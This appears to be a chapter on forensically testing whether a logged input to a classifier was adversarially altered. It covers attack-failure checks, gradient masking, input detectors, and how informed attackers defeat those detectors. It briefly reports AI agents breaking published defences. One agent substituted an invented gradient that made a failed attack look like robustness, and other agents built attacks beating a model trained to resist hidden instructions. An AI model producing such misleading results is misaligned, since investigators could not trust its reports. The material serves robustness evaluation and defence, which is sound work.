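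Calling a classifier "vulnerable" is informative when the description includes a norm, a perturbation budget, a type of input and a comparison. So many models are vulnerable to adversarial samples that the description alone barely narrows down what happened in March. A more useful finding would be that changes of up to 0.05 in frailty and tumour size altered the recommendation for 46 of 50 comparable patients, but for only 12 of the same 50 with the previous version of the model.

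## Telling a robust model from a failed attack

Suppose an investigator attacks the surgery classifier on 100 comparable patients and succeeds on only two. The model may resist small changes, or the attack may have missed changes that would have worked. Either could produce this success rate, so the investigator needs other evidence to tell them apart.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is a property of a model that makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial samples exist. For example, suppose the hospital's software rounds each input to the simplified surgery classifier to one decimal place before computing the score. The patient from the earlier examples, (0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1), still has a score of 0.21. Rounding removes any tiny change to these values, so the score doesn't change and the gradient is zero. FGSM and PGD follow the gradient, so they leave this record unchanged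 if they start from it. But the altered record (0.4, 0.5, 0.1, 0.0) is still an adversarial sample, because its score of −0.07 flips the recommendation to observation.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe three ways a defence can deprive an attack of useful gradients. It may contain a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. It may make random choices, so that the gradient differs between runs. Or it may chain together so many calculations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. They examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven relied on such effects. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the limits that each defence's designers had set.

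Masking can also arise by accident in training. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, plotted how a network's loss changes along the direction of the gradient. The loss rises quickly and stays high in an undefended network, and rises much less in a robust one. In a masked network, it rises sharply very close to the input and then drops, so an attack that takes one large step in that direction can overshoot the peak.

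### Five checks on an attack

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking. Turned into checks, they are:

- An iterative attack should succeed at least as often as a single-step one, because it can correct its course after each step. If FGSM beats PGD, PGD has probably got stuck.
- A white-box attack should succeed at least as often as a black-box one. Someone with the weights can do everything that someone with only the interface can do, so a better black-box result suggests that the gradients are misleading.
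- An attack with an unlimited budget should succeed on every input, since it could replace the whole input with one from another class.
- A larger budget should never reduce the success rate, because it allows every perturbation that the smaller budget allows. A much larger budget should increase it clearly.
- Random search, with 100,000 or more points within the budget, should not find adversarial samples where gradient-based attacks find none.

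These comparisons are fair only if the attacks use the same inputs, norm and definition of success.

Gomes ran most of them on networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent, so a lower figure means a more successful attack. SPSA is a black-box attack.

| Training method | No attack | FGSM 8/255 | FGSM 16/255 | PGD 8/255 | PGD, no limit | SPSA 8/255 | AutoAttack 8/255 |
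|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On PGD samples (8/255) | 66.0 | 35.0 | 17.0 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
| On FGSM samples (16/255) | 71.0 | 77.0 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5 | 76.0 | 74.5 | 73.5 | 4.0 | 73.0 | 39.0 |
| Gradient clipping | 93.0 | 54.0 | 39.0 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 0.0 |

The network trained on PGD samples passes all the checks in the table, and AutoAttack lowers its accuracy only slightly further than PGD does. The network trained on FGSM samples is more accurate under FGSM than on unaltered images, and its accuracy rises further when the budget doubles. PGD fools this network on every image, though a tester who used only FGSM would have thought it extremely robust.

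Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence, fails the unlimited-budget check because it still classifies 4% of the images correctly. Its robust accuracy is more than 30 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, which confirms that PGD had overestimated it.

A network trained with gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training update, is the hardest case for these checks. PGD beats both FGSM and SPSA on this network, does better with a larger budget and succeeds on every image without a limit, but AutoAttack still reduces the remaining 11.5% accuracy to zero. A failed check is therefore good evidence of a problem with the test, but passing every check doesn't prove that the attack found all the adversarial samples it could have.

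### Six indicators of attack failure

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio et al., 2021) introduces indicators that identify which part of an attack went wrong. Most of them need only the record of a single attack.

| Indicator | What it detects | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it returns an error | Use a smooth approximation of the faulty component when computing gradients |
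| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at random points extremely close to the input | Average the loss over many random variations |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial sample but returned a later point that isn't one | Keep the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving when the attack stopped | Use more steps or a different step size |
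| Transfer failure | The result fools a surrogate but not the model under test | Attack a surrogate that includes every component of the real system |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

To detect incomplete optimisation, Pintor and colleagues calculate the share of the total improvement in the loss that came in the last ten steps, and flag the attack if it is 1% or more. If the best loss improved by 4.0 over the whole run and by 0.2 in the last ten steps, the share is 5%, so the attack needed to run longer.

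Silent success is a particular risk for investigators who rely on standard software. Pintor and colleagues found this error in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries at the time, including Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. An old test report may therefore list an attack as failed even though the software found an adversarial sample and discarded it.

Before the main test, the tester can first check a few inputs for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions, since either problem would make the full run pointless. After the run, the tester checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If none of these explains a failed attack, the tester finally reruns it with no limit on the perturbation size.

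The corrections can change the result completely. One defence, a group of networks trained to differ from each other, had a robust accuracy of 48% in a test with ten PGD steps but 0% with 100 steps. A network trained on adversarial samples also had a robust accuracy of 48%, but it triggered no indicator and kept that accuracy.

Pintor and colleagues also attacked six published defences with Auto-PGD, AutoAttack's improved version of PGD. Against each defence, the unlimited attack failed on at least two of the ten images they tried, so they consider those evaluations unreliable. They warn that a stronger attack may still succeed when no indicator is triggered.

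### A forensic test that fails a check

In *AI Forensics*, a 2025/26 master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, Scamardo attacked a face recognition network by running FGSM and PGD on 10,954 face images. The network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for two pictures of the same person. Scamardo measured how far each embedding moved.

The dataset doesn't identify the people in the photographs, so Scamardo could not count false matches. Scamardo instead counted an attack as successful if it moved the embedding by more than 1.0, a threshold chosen in advance to flag only large shifts, not to estimate when a real system would make a mistake. For comparison, the average distance between different people in the same racial group ranged from 1.19 to 1.38.

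| Budget | FGSM success | PGD success | FGSM average shift | PGD average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20% | 0.00% | 0.218 | 0.082 |
| 0.03 | 3.53% | 0.00% | 0.346 | 0.188 |
| 0.05 | 10.06% | 0.00% | 0.393 | 0.258 |
| 0.10 | 24.20% | 0.00% | 0.450 | 0.355 |

This fails the check that an iterative attack should do at least as well as a single-step one. At a budget of 0.10, FGSM succeeded on about 2,650 images. If both attacks measured the budget with the same norm, those altered images were also within PGD's budget, but PGD found no image that passed the threshold. An investigator who had run only PGD would have reported a success rate of zero.

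Scamardo correctly writes that the PGD result depends on the loss, step size, number of steps and threshold, and that it doesn't show that the network resists iterative attacks in general. Scamardo doesn't establish which setting was responsible, but recorded the PGD settings and the shift for every image in the result files, so another examiner can investigate.

The threshold is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because PGD's average shift was also smaller at every budget. At a budget of 0.10, about 5% of PGD's shifts were larger than 0.503, so lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.503 would give PGD a success rate of about 5%, while FGSM's would still be at least 24.20%.

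An investigator with this result could continue as follows:

1. Run PGD for a single step from the original image, with a step size equal to the whole budget. With the same loss, this is simply FGSM and should reproduce its results. If it doesn't, the two programs differ in some other way.
2. Start PGD from the altered images on which FGSM succeeded, and keep the best point of each run. PGD then can't do worse than FGSM on those images.
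3. Change the loss. For example, one version could push the embedding away from its original position, and another could pull it towards the embedding of a particular person.
4. Vary the step size and the number of steps. Ten steps of 0.002 can change a pixel by at most 0.02, which is only a fifth of a budget of 0.10.
5. Use several random starting points. If the loss is the distance from the original embedding, it is at its minimum on the unaltered image, where the gradient gives no useful direction.
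6. Report success at several thresholds, including the one the deployed system uses to declare a match.

A black-box attack and an unlimited budget would complete the checks. Until then, the investigator can report FGSM's 24.20% as a minimum.

### The same training method with different results

A vendor may argue that its model is robust because it used a respected training method such as TRADES, which trains a network to be accurate on ordinary inputs and to keep its output stable when they change slightly. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100 with settings that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training.

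One network had a robust accuracy of 24.4% under ten steps of PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, which is a normal difference. Another had 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. Square, the attack in AutoAttack that doesn't use gradients, reduced the second network's accuracy to 12.2% on its own. Li and colleagues concluded that this network was masking its gradients, because a black-box attack had reduced its accuracy more than a white-box one. PGD alone would have ranked the second network above the first, although it was about half as robust.

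How often this happened depended on the settings. Li and colleagues counted a network as unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 percentage points higher under PGD than under Square. With the default settings, including batches of 256 images, seven of ten networks were unstable. All ten were unstable with batches of 128, and none were with batches of 512. Giving more weight to stability under perturbation also reduced the problem.

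The investigator needs to test the preserved model itself, not another one trained in the same way. If PGD succeeds less often on the March version of the surgery classifier than on the February version, the vendor may have made the model more robust, or retraining may have masked its gradients. Running a black-box attack on both versions would help distinguish these explanations.

Li and colleagues also use a quicker measure, the first-order stationary condition. It uses the gradient at the point where the attack stopped to estimate how much further the loss could rise within the budget. A value near zero means the attack has converged, while a large value suggests masking. Talluri's framework applies this measure before running attacks that need more computation, and it was right about masking in 92% of the configurations it flagged. The 92% doesn't account for masked models that the framework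 missed.

### Defences that make random choices

Diffusion-based purification defends a classifier by cleaning each image before classification. It adds random noise to drown out any perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found two reasons why the good results in earlier tests had overestimated this defence.

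Computing exact gradients through the many purification steps takes a lot of memory, and the programs that worked around this contained errors. In one program, rounding made the gradient calculation use slightly different time steps from the purification itself.

The earlier tests also purified each altered image only once. Because the noise is random, the same image can fool the classifier on one attempt and not on the next. If an altered image succeeds 20% of the time, a single test will record a failure four times out of five, but someone who submits the image ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had already pointed out this problem, but Kassis and colleagues found errors in its gradients too.

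With both problems corrected, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. Purifying several copies of each input and taking a majority vote helped somewhat, but another attack by Kassis and colleagues still reduced robust accuracy to about zero. *TARO*, a 2026 paper, similarly reports 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two standard purifiers, although its own purifier remained substantially more robust.

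If the deployed classifier uses randomness, an investigator should run each altered input many times and report how often it succeeds. The investigator should also replay the disputed input many times, because one correct answer now doesn't rule out a wrong one in March.

### Leaving the test to an AI agent

Adapting an attack to an unusual model takes expertise that many investigators lack, but an AI agent may be able to help. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents can break published defences for image classifiers. The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return versions of the images altered within a fixed perturbation budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its original value.

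The best combination of agents broke 87% of the defences that experts had rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 37% of those in researchers' original code. Results on the exercises were a poor guide to performance on the original code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the exercises and Claude Opus 4 broke 79%, but they broke 13% and 30% of the defences in the original code.

An earlier version of the paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), breaks the task into steps. Of 51 real implementations, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 to run in the required form, computed gradients for 22, and made FGSM work on 13 and PGD on 11. When a defence obscured its gradients, the agent never found the right correction. In one case, it replaced a difficult calculation with an invented gradient that had nothing to do with the model's decision. An attack using such a gradient runs without an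 error message but finds no adversarial samples, so a careless reader could mistake the result for robustness.

These figures are from 2025, and current agents are much more capable. In *Claudini* (2026), agents that could draw on more than 30 existing methods developed new attacks on language models. Against a model trained to resist instructions hidden in its input, their best attack succeeded every time, compared with 82% of the time for the best earlier automated method. *Claudini* argues that every evaluation of a defence should now include at least this kind of automated, tailored attack. Its experiments don't cover image or tabular classifiers, but the approach could suit them, since a program can score each attempt.

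If an agent reports that it found nothing, the investigator should ask for its code and the full record of each attack, and apply the same checks they would to a human expert's test.

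## Tests on a single logged input

Besides attacking the model to see how easily somebody could have fooled it, Edwards and colleagues propose testing the logged input itself. A detector for single inputs computes one number from the input, called a statistic, and flags the input if the statistic exceeds a threshold. A common way to set the threshold is to compute the statistic for, say, 1,000 ordinary inputs, sort the results from lowest to highest and use the 950th. The detector will then wrongly flag about 5% of similar ordinary inputs, so the investigator can set the false positive rate without any adversarial samples.

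The detection rate is harder to estimate because it depends on the attack, which nobody has identified. Many papers instead report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Changing the input and comparing the outputs

Many adversarial perturbations are so finely tuned that a simple change to the input can stop them from working. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) observes that inputs often contain far more detail than classification requires, which gives an attacker more ways to alter them. Squeezing removes some of that detail, for instance by rounding each pixel to fewer brightness levels or by smoothing the image. The detector then compares the model's outputs on the original and squeezed inputs.

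Suppose the hospital also has a network that reads brain scans and chooses among the same three recommendations as the surgery classifier. The table gives invented probabilities for one suspicious scan.

| Version of the scan | Microsurgery | Radiosurgery | Observation | L1 distance from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As logged | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | |
| Fewer brightness levels | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
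| Smoothed | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 1.30 |

The last column gives the distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes in the three probabilities. For the smoothed scan, the changes are 0.65, 0.04 and 0.61, so the distance is 1.30. This is the largest distance in the column, so it is the test statistic. If 950 of 1,000 ordinary scans score below 1.10, the threshold is 1.10 and the detector flags this scan. Reporting how many ordinary scans scored at least 1.30 is more informative. If eight did, this scan is among the most unstable 1%.

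If smoothing a logged scan changes the network's answer, the scan isn't necessarily adversarial. The answer can be just as unstable for an unaltered scan close to the decision boundary. Smoothing might also erase a tumour that is only a few pixels wide, in which case the answer should change.

Roth and colleagues' *The Odds are Odd* (2019) uses random noise instead. The detector adds noise to several copies of the input and records the network's raw scores for each. Suppose the logged scan scores 5.0 for microsurgery, 2.3 for radiosurgery and 1.9 for observation, so observation is 3.1 behind microsurgery. Averaged over the noisy copies, the gap is only 0.6, so it has shrunk by 2.5. If noise shrinks this gap by 0.5 on average for ordinary scans labelled microsurgery, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the statistic is (2.5 − 0.5)/0.5 = 4. The investigator does the same for radiosurgery, takes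 the larger result and compares it with a threshold set using ordinary scans.

Microsurgery still has the highest score in this example, so the noise test can flag an input even when the decision doesn't change. It can also suggest the original label, which here would be observation.

The noise test cannot detect tampering on the simplified surgery classifier. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of four values, so adding noise with a mean of zero leaves the average score unchanged, whether or not anyone altered the record. The test works only where the model's scores are nonlinear near the input.

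Both tests need only the model's scores. *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes a test that also needs the weights, to measure how consistent the gradients are around the input. This test assumes that a network behaves more linearly near an adversarial sample than near an ordinary input.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, October 2026) describes a detector that combines this idea with many other measurements. It uses models similar to CLIP, which measure how well a picture matches a phrase. The detector compares the picture with 70 general phrases about subjects such as animals, vehicles and food, and condenses the results into 43 numbers. Two of these measure how much the responses change when the picture is slightly shifted, blurred or altered in contrast. A small network, trained on ordinary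 and adversarial pictures, turns the 43 numbers into a score.

They tested the detector on three datasets of small images, with three versions of the underlying model. On CIFAR-10, at a 5% false positive rate, the detector trained on PGD samples detected 92.85% of PGD samples. A version with only the basic phrase statistics detected 74.10%, and adding the two stability measurements raised that to 88.25%. Detectors trained on PGD had AUCs between 0.90 and 0.998 on four attacks that were not in their training data. All the attacks targeted the same model that the detector used to process the images, so it is unclear whether a hospital could use a public CLIP model to detect attacks on its own separate neural network.

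### Position among the model's internal activations

Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a list of numbers called activations. A scan altered to get the label "microsurgery" may have activations unlike those of ordinary microsurgery scans. Three older statistics measure this difference.

**Kernel density** measures how close the logged input is to stored training inputs of the predicted class, and a low density suggests that the input may be adversarial. It is the average of exp(−d²/σ²) over those training inputs, where d is the distance between the logged input's activations and the training input's activations, and σ is a chosen width. With σ = 2, three stored scans at distances 1, 2 and 3 give a density of 0.42, while distances of 4, 5 and 6 give 0.007.

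**Local intrinsic dimensionality** is calculated from an input's distances to its k nearest neighbours. It equals −1 divided by the average of ln(dᵢ/dₖ), where dᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour and dₖ is the largest of these distances. The value is high when the neighbours are all nearly the same distance away, and a higher value is more suspicious. For example, neighbours at distances of 2, 3 and 4 give about 3, while neighbours at 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 19.

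**Mahalanobis distance** measures how far the input is from the average of its class, allowing for how much ordinary inputs vary in each direction. Its square is (z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ), where z is the list of activations, μ the class average and Σ the covariance matrix. For example, a layer might have two uncorrelated activations that average 4 and 2 for microsurgery scans, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. A logged scan with activations of 5 and 4 would then have a squared distance of (1/1)² + (2/0.5)² = 17. If the activations follow a normal distribution, 95% of ordinary scans have a squared distance below 6.

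These calculations need the weights, or at least software that exports the activations, and a good set of ordinary inputs. Some detectors use a second network, trained on the activations, instead of a chosen formula. *DLA* (Sperl, Kao and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to image, text and audio models and reported that the detector also recognised attacks it had not been trained on.

The newest detector of this kind uses a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) trained such autoencoders on the activations of a model that describes pictures in words. The detector uses the 256 features, out of 32,768, that respond most strongly to adversarial pictures compared with clean ones. The statistic is the average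 number of these features active in each part of the picture. The strongest version averages the counts from three layers. The threshold is set to flag 2% of a separate set of 100 clean pictures.

Each test set contained 100 clean and 100 adversarial pictures. Using three layers, the detector recognised 90% to 99% of the adversarial samples from two attacks it had not seen. Judging by its precision, it wrongly flagged at most about two of the 100 clean pictures. A version that used only one of the later layers recognised as few as 28% of the adversarial samples.

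Changing the type of image caused more trouble. When the features and threshold came from medical images and the test used ordinary photographs, the worst-case precision implies a false positive rate of about 22%, eleven times the intended rate. A hospital using a detector calibrated on photographs could have the same problem. In one test of a detector calibrated that way, the implied false positive rate on medical images was 13%. The ordinary inputs used for calibration should therefore come from the same clinic, scanner and period as the suspicious input.

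A detector also has to be fitted to the model it is used on. One fitted to the February version of a network may be useless on the March version, because retraining can change the activations. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested a detector on a network with a different design from the one it was fitted to. The detector summarises activations from four stages of the network and examines how the summaries relate to each other. Reused without adaptation, it had an AUC of 0.299, meaning it usually scored an ordinary image as more suspicious than an adversarial one.

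GraphRectify keeps the core of the old detector and trains a small set of corrections for the new network. This raised the AUC to 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a new detector trained from scratch. With only 1% of the new network's training data, training from scratch did better, with an AUC of 0.789 compared with 0.764 for GraphRectify.

The experiments covered three image datasets, three pairs of networks and four attacks. The detectors were trained on ordinary PGD samples, but every attack in the final test took the detector into account. The AUC ranged from 0.836 under FGSM to 0.912 under a version of Auto-PGD. At a fixed threshold, GraphRectify's accuracy was 70.8%. This figure counts misses and false alarms together, so it doesn't give a false positive rate. GraphRectify needs the weights of both the old and the new network.

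### Comparing the classifier with a second network

A second network can also check the classifier's answer rather than its activations. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) copy the classifier and train the copy, which they call a verifier, to give the correct label on adversarial samples that fool the original. The statistic is 1 minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's answer. If the classifier recommends microsurgery and the verifier gives microsurgery a probability of 0.12, the statistic is 0.88.

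Each class has its own threshold, set to flag 5% of the clean calibration inputs that receive that label. On new clean images from three collections, the actual false positive rates were between 5.1% and 5.6%. The adversarial test was demanding because every attack was designed with knowledge of the verifier. On CIFAR-10, the verifier detected about 39% of the PGD samples at a 5% false positive rate, and nearly the same share for two L-infinity attacks that were not used in its training.

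The verifier detected only 2.7% of samples from an unseen L2-norm attack on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on photographs of house numbers, which is lower than the false positive rate, although it detected 62% on the third collection. An investigator who doesn't know which norm the attacker used can't treat a negative result from this verifier as evidence that the image is clean.

The "signatures" in the paper's subtitle are patterns of activations that help generate harder training samples. They made the verifier more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images but worse at detection. Without them, the AUC under PGD rose from 0.79 to 0.83. Most of the benefit came from training on attacks that target the verifier. Building a verifier requires the classifier's weights, but using one requires only the image and the classifier's answer. A vendor could therefore give an investigator the verifier and keep the classifier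 private.

### Traces in the image itself

Some detectors don't use the deployed classifier at all. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces each picture to 51 statistics and gives these to a small conventional classifier. Nine describe how the picture's detail is divided between coarse and fine patterns, 39 describe how sharply and in which directions brightness changes, and the other three measure edges, texture and the distance from a reference set of normal pictures. The share of medium-sized patterns was among the most useful statistics.

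Yang and colleagues used 3,000 ordinary and 3,000 adversarial images for each of four attack sets: FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial photographs. Detectors trained and tested on the same attack were between 97.8% and 99.85% accurate. On unseen attacks, accuracy ranged from about 86% to 99.6%. The paper describes DAmageNet as reserved for testing, but its results include detectors trained on it, so it helps to check whether a quoted figure comes from one of those detectors.

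Accuracy alone doesn't determine the false positive rate. A version based on decision trees and trained on Carlini-Wagner samples was 89.84% accurate on DAmageNet. With equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial images, its false positive rate could be anything from 0% to about 20%. The AUC in the same test was 0.9925, so the scores separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the threshold was poorly set. An investigator could do better by setting a new threshold using ordinary images from the case.

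Small perturbations are harder to detect this way. In another test, on pictures altered to make a chatbot ignore its rules, detection accuracy was 98.2% when the perturbation had no limit and 86.8% when it had an L-infinity limit of 16/255. That limit is still twice the one usually used for small photographs.

### Searching for a patch

An attacker may change one small area a lot rather than the whole picture slightly. An investigator can look for such a patch by covering one part of the picture at a time and rerunning the model. For a scan of 224 by 224 pixels, a grey square 32 pixels wide that moves in steps of 16 pixels has 13 × 13 = 169 positions. The test statistic is the largest drop in the probability of the recorded answer.

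Covering a real tumour would also cause a large drop, so the investigator needs to test the suspicious area on other pictures. SentiNet, a 2020 detector by Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, uses this idea. Suppose the investigator pastes the area onto 100 ordinary scans that the network labels "observation", and the network then labels 92 of them "microsurgery". If pieces of the same size from genuine microsurgery scans change the label of only 15, the area has an effect that ordinary tissue doesn't. It could be an adversarial patch or a backdoor trigger, and the test can't distinguish them.

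### Weights and compressed logs

If the log contains only a compressed copy of the scan, the first step is to check whether that copy still produces the recorded decision. Sperl and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which JPEG compression restored the correct label of images altered with FGSM, but many other adversarial images, especially those from the Carlini-Wagner attack, were still misclassified.

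| Test | Needs the weights? | Use on a compressed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Squeezing or noise | No, only scores | Possible if the wrong decision recurs, but compression may already have removed the least stable perturbations |
| Internal activations | Yes, or exported activations | Possible if the wrong decision recurs |
| Second network | To build it, but not to use it | Possible if the wrong decision recurs |
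| Image statistics | No | Least reliable, because compression changes the same fine patterns |
| Patch search | No | Usually possible, because a patch is large and often visible |

In every case, the ordinary scans used to set the threshold need the same compression as the logged scan. Otherwise the detector may flag the logged scan simply because it is a JPEG.

If the classifier no longer gives the recorded answer on the compressed copy, most of these tests can reveal little. The mismatch is still useful, because comparing the answers before and after compression amounts to a squeezing test. If only three of 1,000 routine scans from the same log show a similar mismatch, the suspicious scan was unusually sensitive to compression, though perhaps only because it was close to the decision boundary.

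### Text and tables

Tests for text work the same way but change words instead of pixels. In 2022, Mosca and colleagues proposed a detector that removes each word in turn and records how much the classifier's scores change. If an attacker swapped in one word to flip the decision, removing that word may flip it back. Suppose a triage system labels a doctor's note "urgent" with a score 2.0 above the alternative, and removing the word "bulk" leaves it 1.5 below. The investigator can compare this drop of 3.5 with the largest drops in other urgent notes. Some ordinary notes will also depend on one word, such as "haemorrhage", so it helps to check which word caused the drop.

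Another approach, from 2021, replaces rare words with common synonyms and measures the change in the classifier's confidence. It works because synonym-based attacks often introduce rare words. Rare words are normal in medical notes, so a threshold set on film reviews would raise many false alarms there.

For tabular data, Devos and colleagues published a method in 2023 that works on classifiers made of decision trees. Each tree sends a record to one of its end points, called leaves. The method finds the training record most similar to the logged record among those with the same predicted class, then counts the trees in which the two reach different leaves. If a suspicious record differs in 40 of 100 trees and 95% of ordinary records differ in at most 15, the suspicious record has an unusual combination of values for its predicted class. The test requires access to the model itself, because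 an ordinary interface doesn't return the leaves.

A consistency check can be stronger than any of these tests. If a logged record breaks a rule that the hospital's software enforces, such as the rule that the growth index is half the tumour size, either somebody changed the numbers after the software calculated them or the software has a bug. An attacker who typed a false tumour size into the form would pass this check, because the software would calculate a matching index.

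Statistical tests are unlikely to detect the smallest changes to tabular data, such as the clerk's one-unit change to a blood pressure reading, because the altered record is as ordinary as the original. The investigator would have to compare the record with another source, such as the monitor that took the reading.

### Attackers who know the detector

All these detection rates depend on what the attacker knew. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers and found that, for every detector, an attacker who knew it could defeat it. Five of the detectors made the classifier no more robust, three helped slightly, and two helped only on simple images.

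One of the ten detectors adds an extra class, "adversarial", to the classifier. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the samples from an attacker who didn't know about it. Attackers who knew about it succeeded every time, with perturbations only about 10% larger than without the detector (an average L2 norm of 2.26 instead of 2.05).

*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that later researchers with full access also exposed flaws in the noise test, and traced them to the mistaken belief that a test built for some adversarial samples will work for all of them. The inventors of feature squeezing claimed success only against attacks that don't adapt, and warned in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) that good results against known attacks don't rule out better attacks.

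Newer experiments agree. In the November 2026 tests, Vashagh and Razavi-Far let attackers target a simple Mahalanobis detector directly, and it caught none of the adversarial CIFAR-10 images at a 5% false positive rate. The response-profile detector did better in its own tests against informed attackers, with average AUCs of 0.79 and 0.84 on two collections, but it scored much higher against attackers who ignored it.

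### Why a strong detector implies a strong classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that any robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier at half the perturbation budget, which helps explain why so many detectors fail.

In the theorem, the detector and classifier form one system that either gives a label or rejects the input. The system is robust on an input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it. The new classifier never rejects anything. Given an input x̂, it works as follows:

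1. Run the original system on x̂. If the system gives a label, use that label.
2. If the system rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts.
3. Use the label of that accepted input. If there isn't one, choose a label at random.

Suppose the original system is robust on x at distance ε, and somebody has altered x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The new classifier then gives the right label, for these reasons:

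- If the system accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x.
- If the system rejects x̂, the search is certain to find an accepted input, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x.
- The search may find some other input x′ first. But x′ is at most ε/2 from x̂, and x̂ is at most ε/2 from x, so x′ is at most ε from x. Any label the system gives to x′ is therefore correct as well.

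Suppose the input is a single value, x = 0.50, and ε = 0.10. An attacker changes the value to 0.55, and the system rejects it. The new classifier searches from 0.50 to 0.60. This range includes x and lies within 0.10 of it, so every label the search can find is correct.

The search in step 2 would take far too long for a real image, so this classifier is impractical. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative. The new classifier needs no extra training data, and researchers know of no way to make classifiers much more robust only by using more computing time on each input. Very good results for a detector would therefore imply a classifier far more robust than any that exists, so they more likely come from a mistake in the detector's evaluation.

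To apply this to published detectors, Tramèr subtracts the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100% to get the minimum robust accuracy that the results imply. For one CIFAR-10 detector, this was 100% − (20% + 19% + 5%) = 56% at an L2 budget of 4. By the theorem, a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2 should then be possible, but the best one Tramèr knew of had 10%.

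Of the 14 detectors Tramèr checked, the claims for 12 implied a classifier better than the best at the time. These 12 included feature squeezing and the original detectors based on kernel density, local intrinsic dimensionality and Mahalanobis distance. The noise test was one of the two exceptions, implying 66% when the best classifier had 79%. Informed attackers defeated it too, so a claim can pass this check and still be wrong.

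The claim for the 2026 verifier is much more modest. On CIFAR-10, its false positive rate was 5.6%, it missed 57.2% of the PGD samples at the same thresholds, and the classifier's ordinary error rate was 7.0%. Subtracting these three rates from 100% leaves about 30% at a budget of 8/255, which implies a classifier with 30% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 79%, so the claim is easy to believe.

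The theorem also works in reverse, so a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε, though again an impractical one. Results with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern closely. One certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. The theorem doesn't cover patches, because the last step of the proof relies on a true distance, and the usual measure of a patch's size isn't one.

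### Choosing the test after the attack

An investigator has an advantage over a live detector because the investigator can choose a test after the attacker has finished. The theorem and the 2017 experiments assume the opposite order, in which the defender chooses a detector and the attacker then responds to it. The logged input can't change, and the investigator can use any test, including one that nobody had invented when the attack took place. If the suspicious scan dates from March 2026, its sender couldn't have designed it to get past a verifier that was published that November and trained for this investigation.

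The investigator also has an easier task than a robust detector, which has to handle every possible perturbation within the budget. The investigator only has to recognise the one in the log, so a detector that would be useless as a permanent filter may still give good evidence about an old input.

This advantage is limited because a weak test is still weak when it is chosen late. Carlini and Wagner found that six of the ten detectors were much less effective than believed, even against attackers who didn't know about them. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on adversarial samples caught 70% of the attacks only with a false positive rate of 40%.

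If the attacker made the scan's activations look ordinary to one detector, a new detector that uses the same layer may miss it too. Noise and smoothing tests may also miss an input far past the decision boundary, even if the attacker didn't know about them. It helps to combine tests that measure different things, such as an activation test and a test of the image itself.

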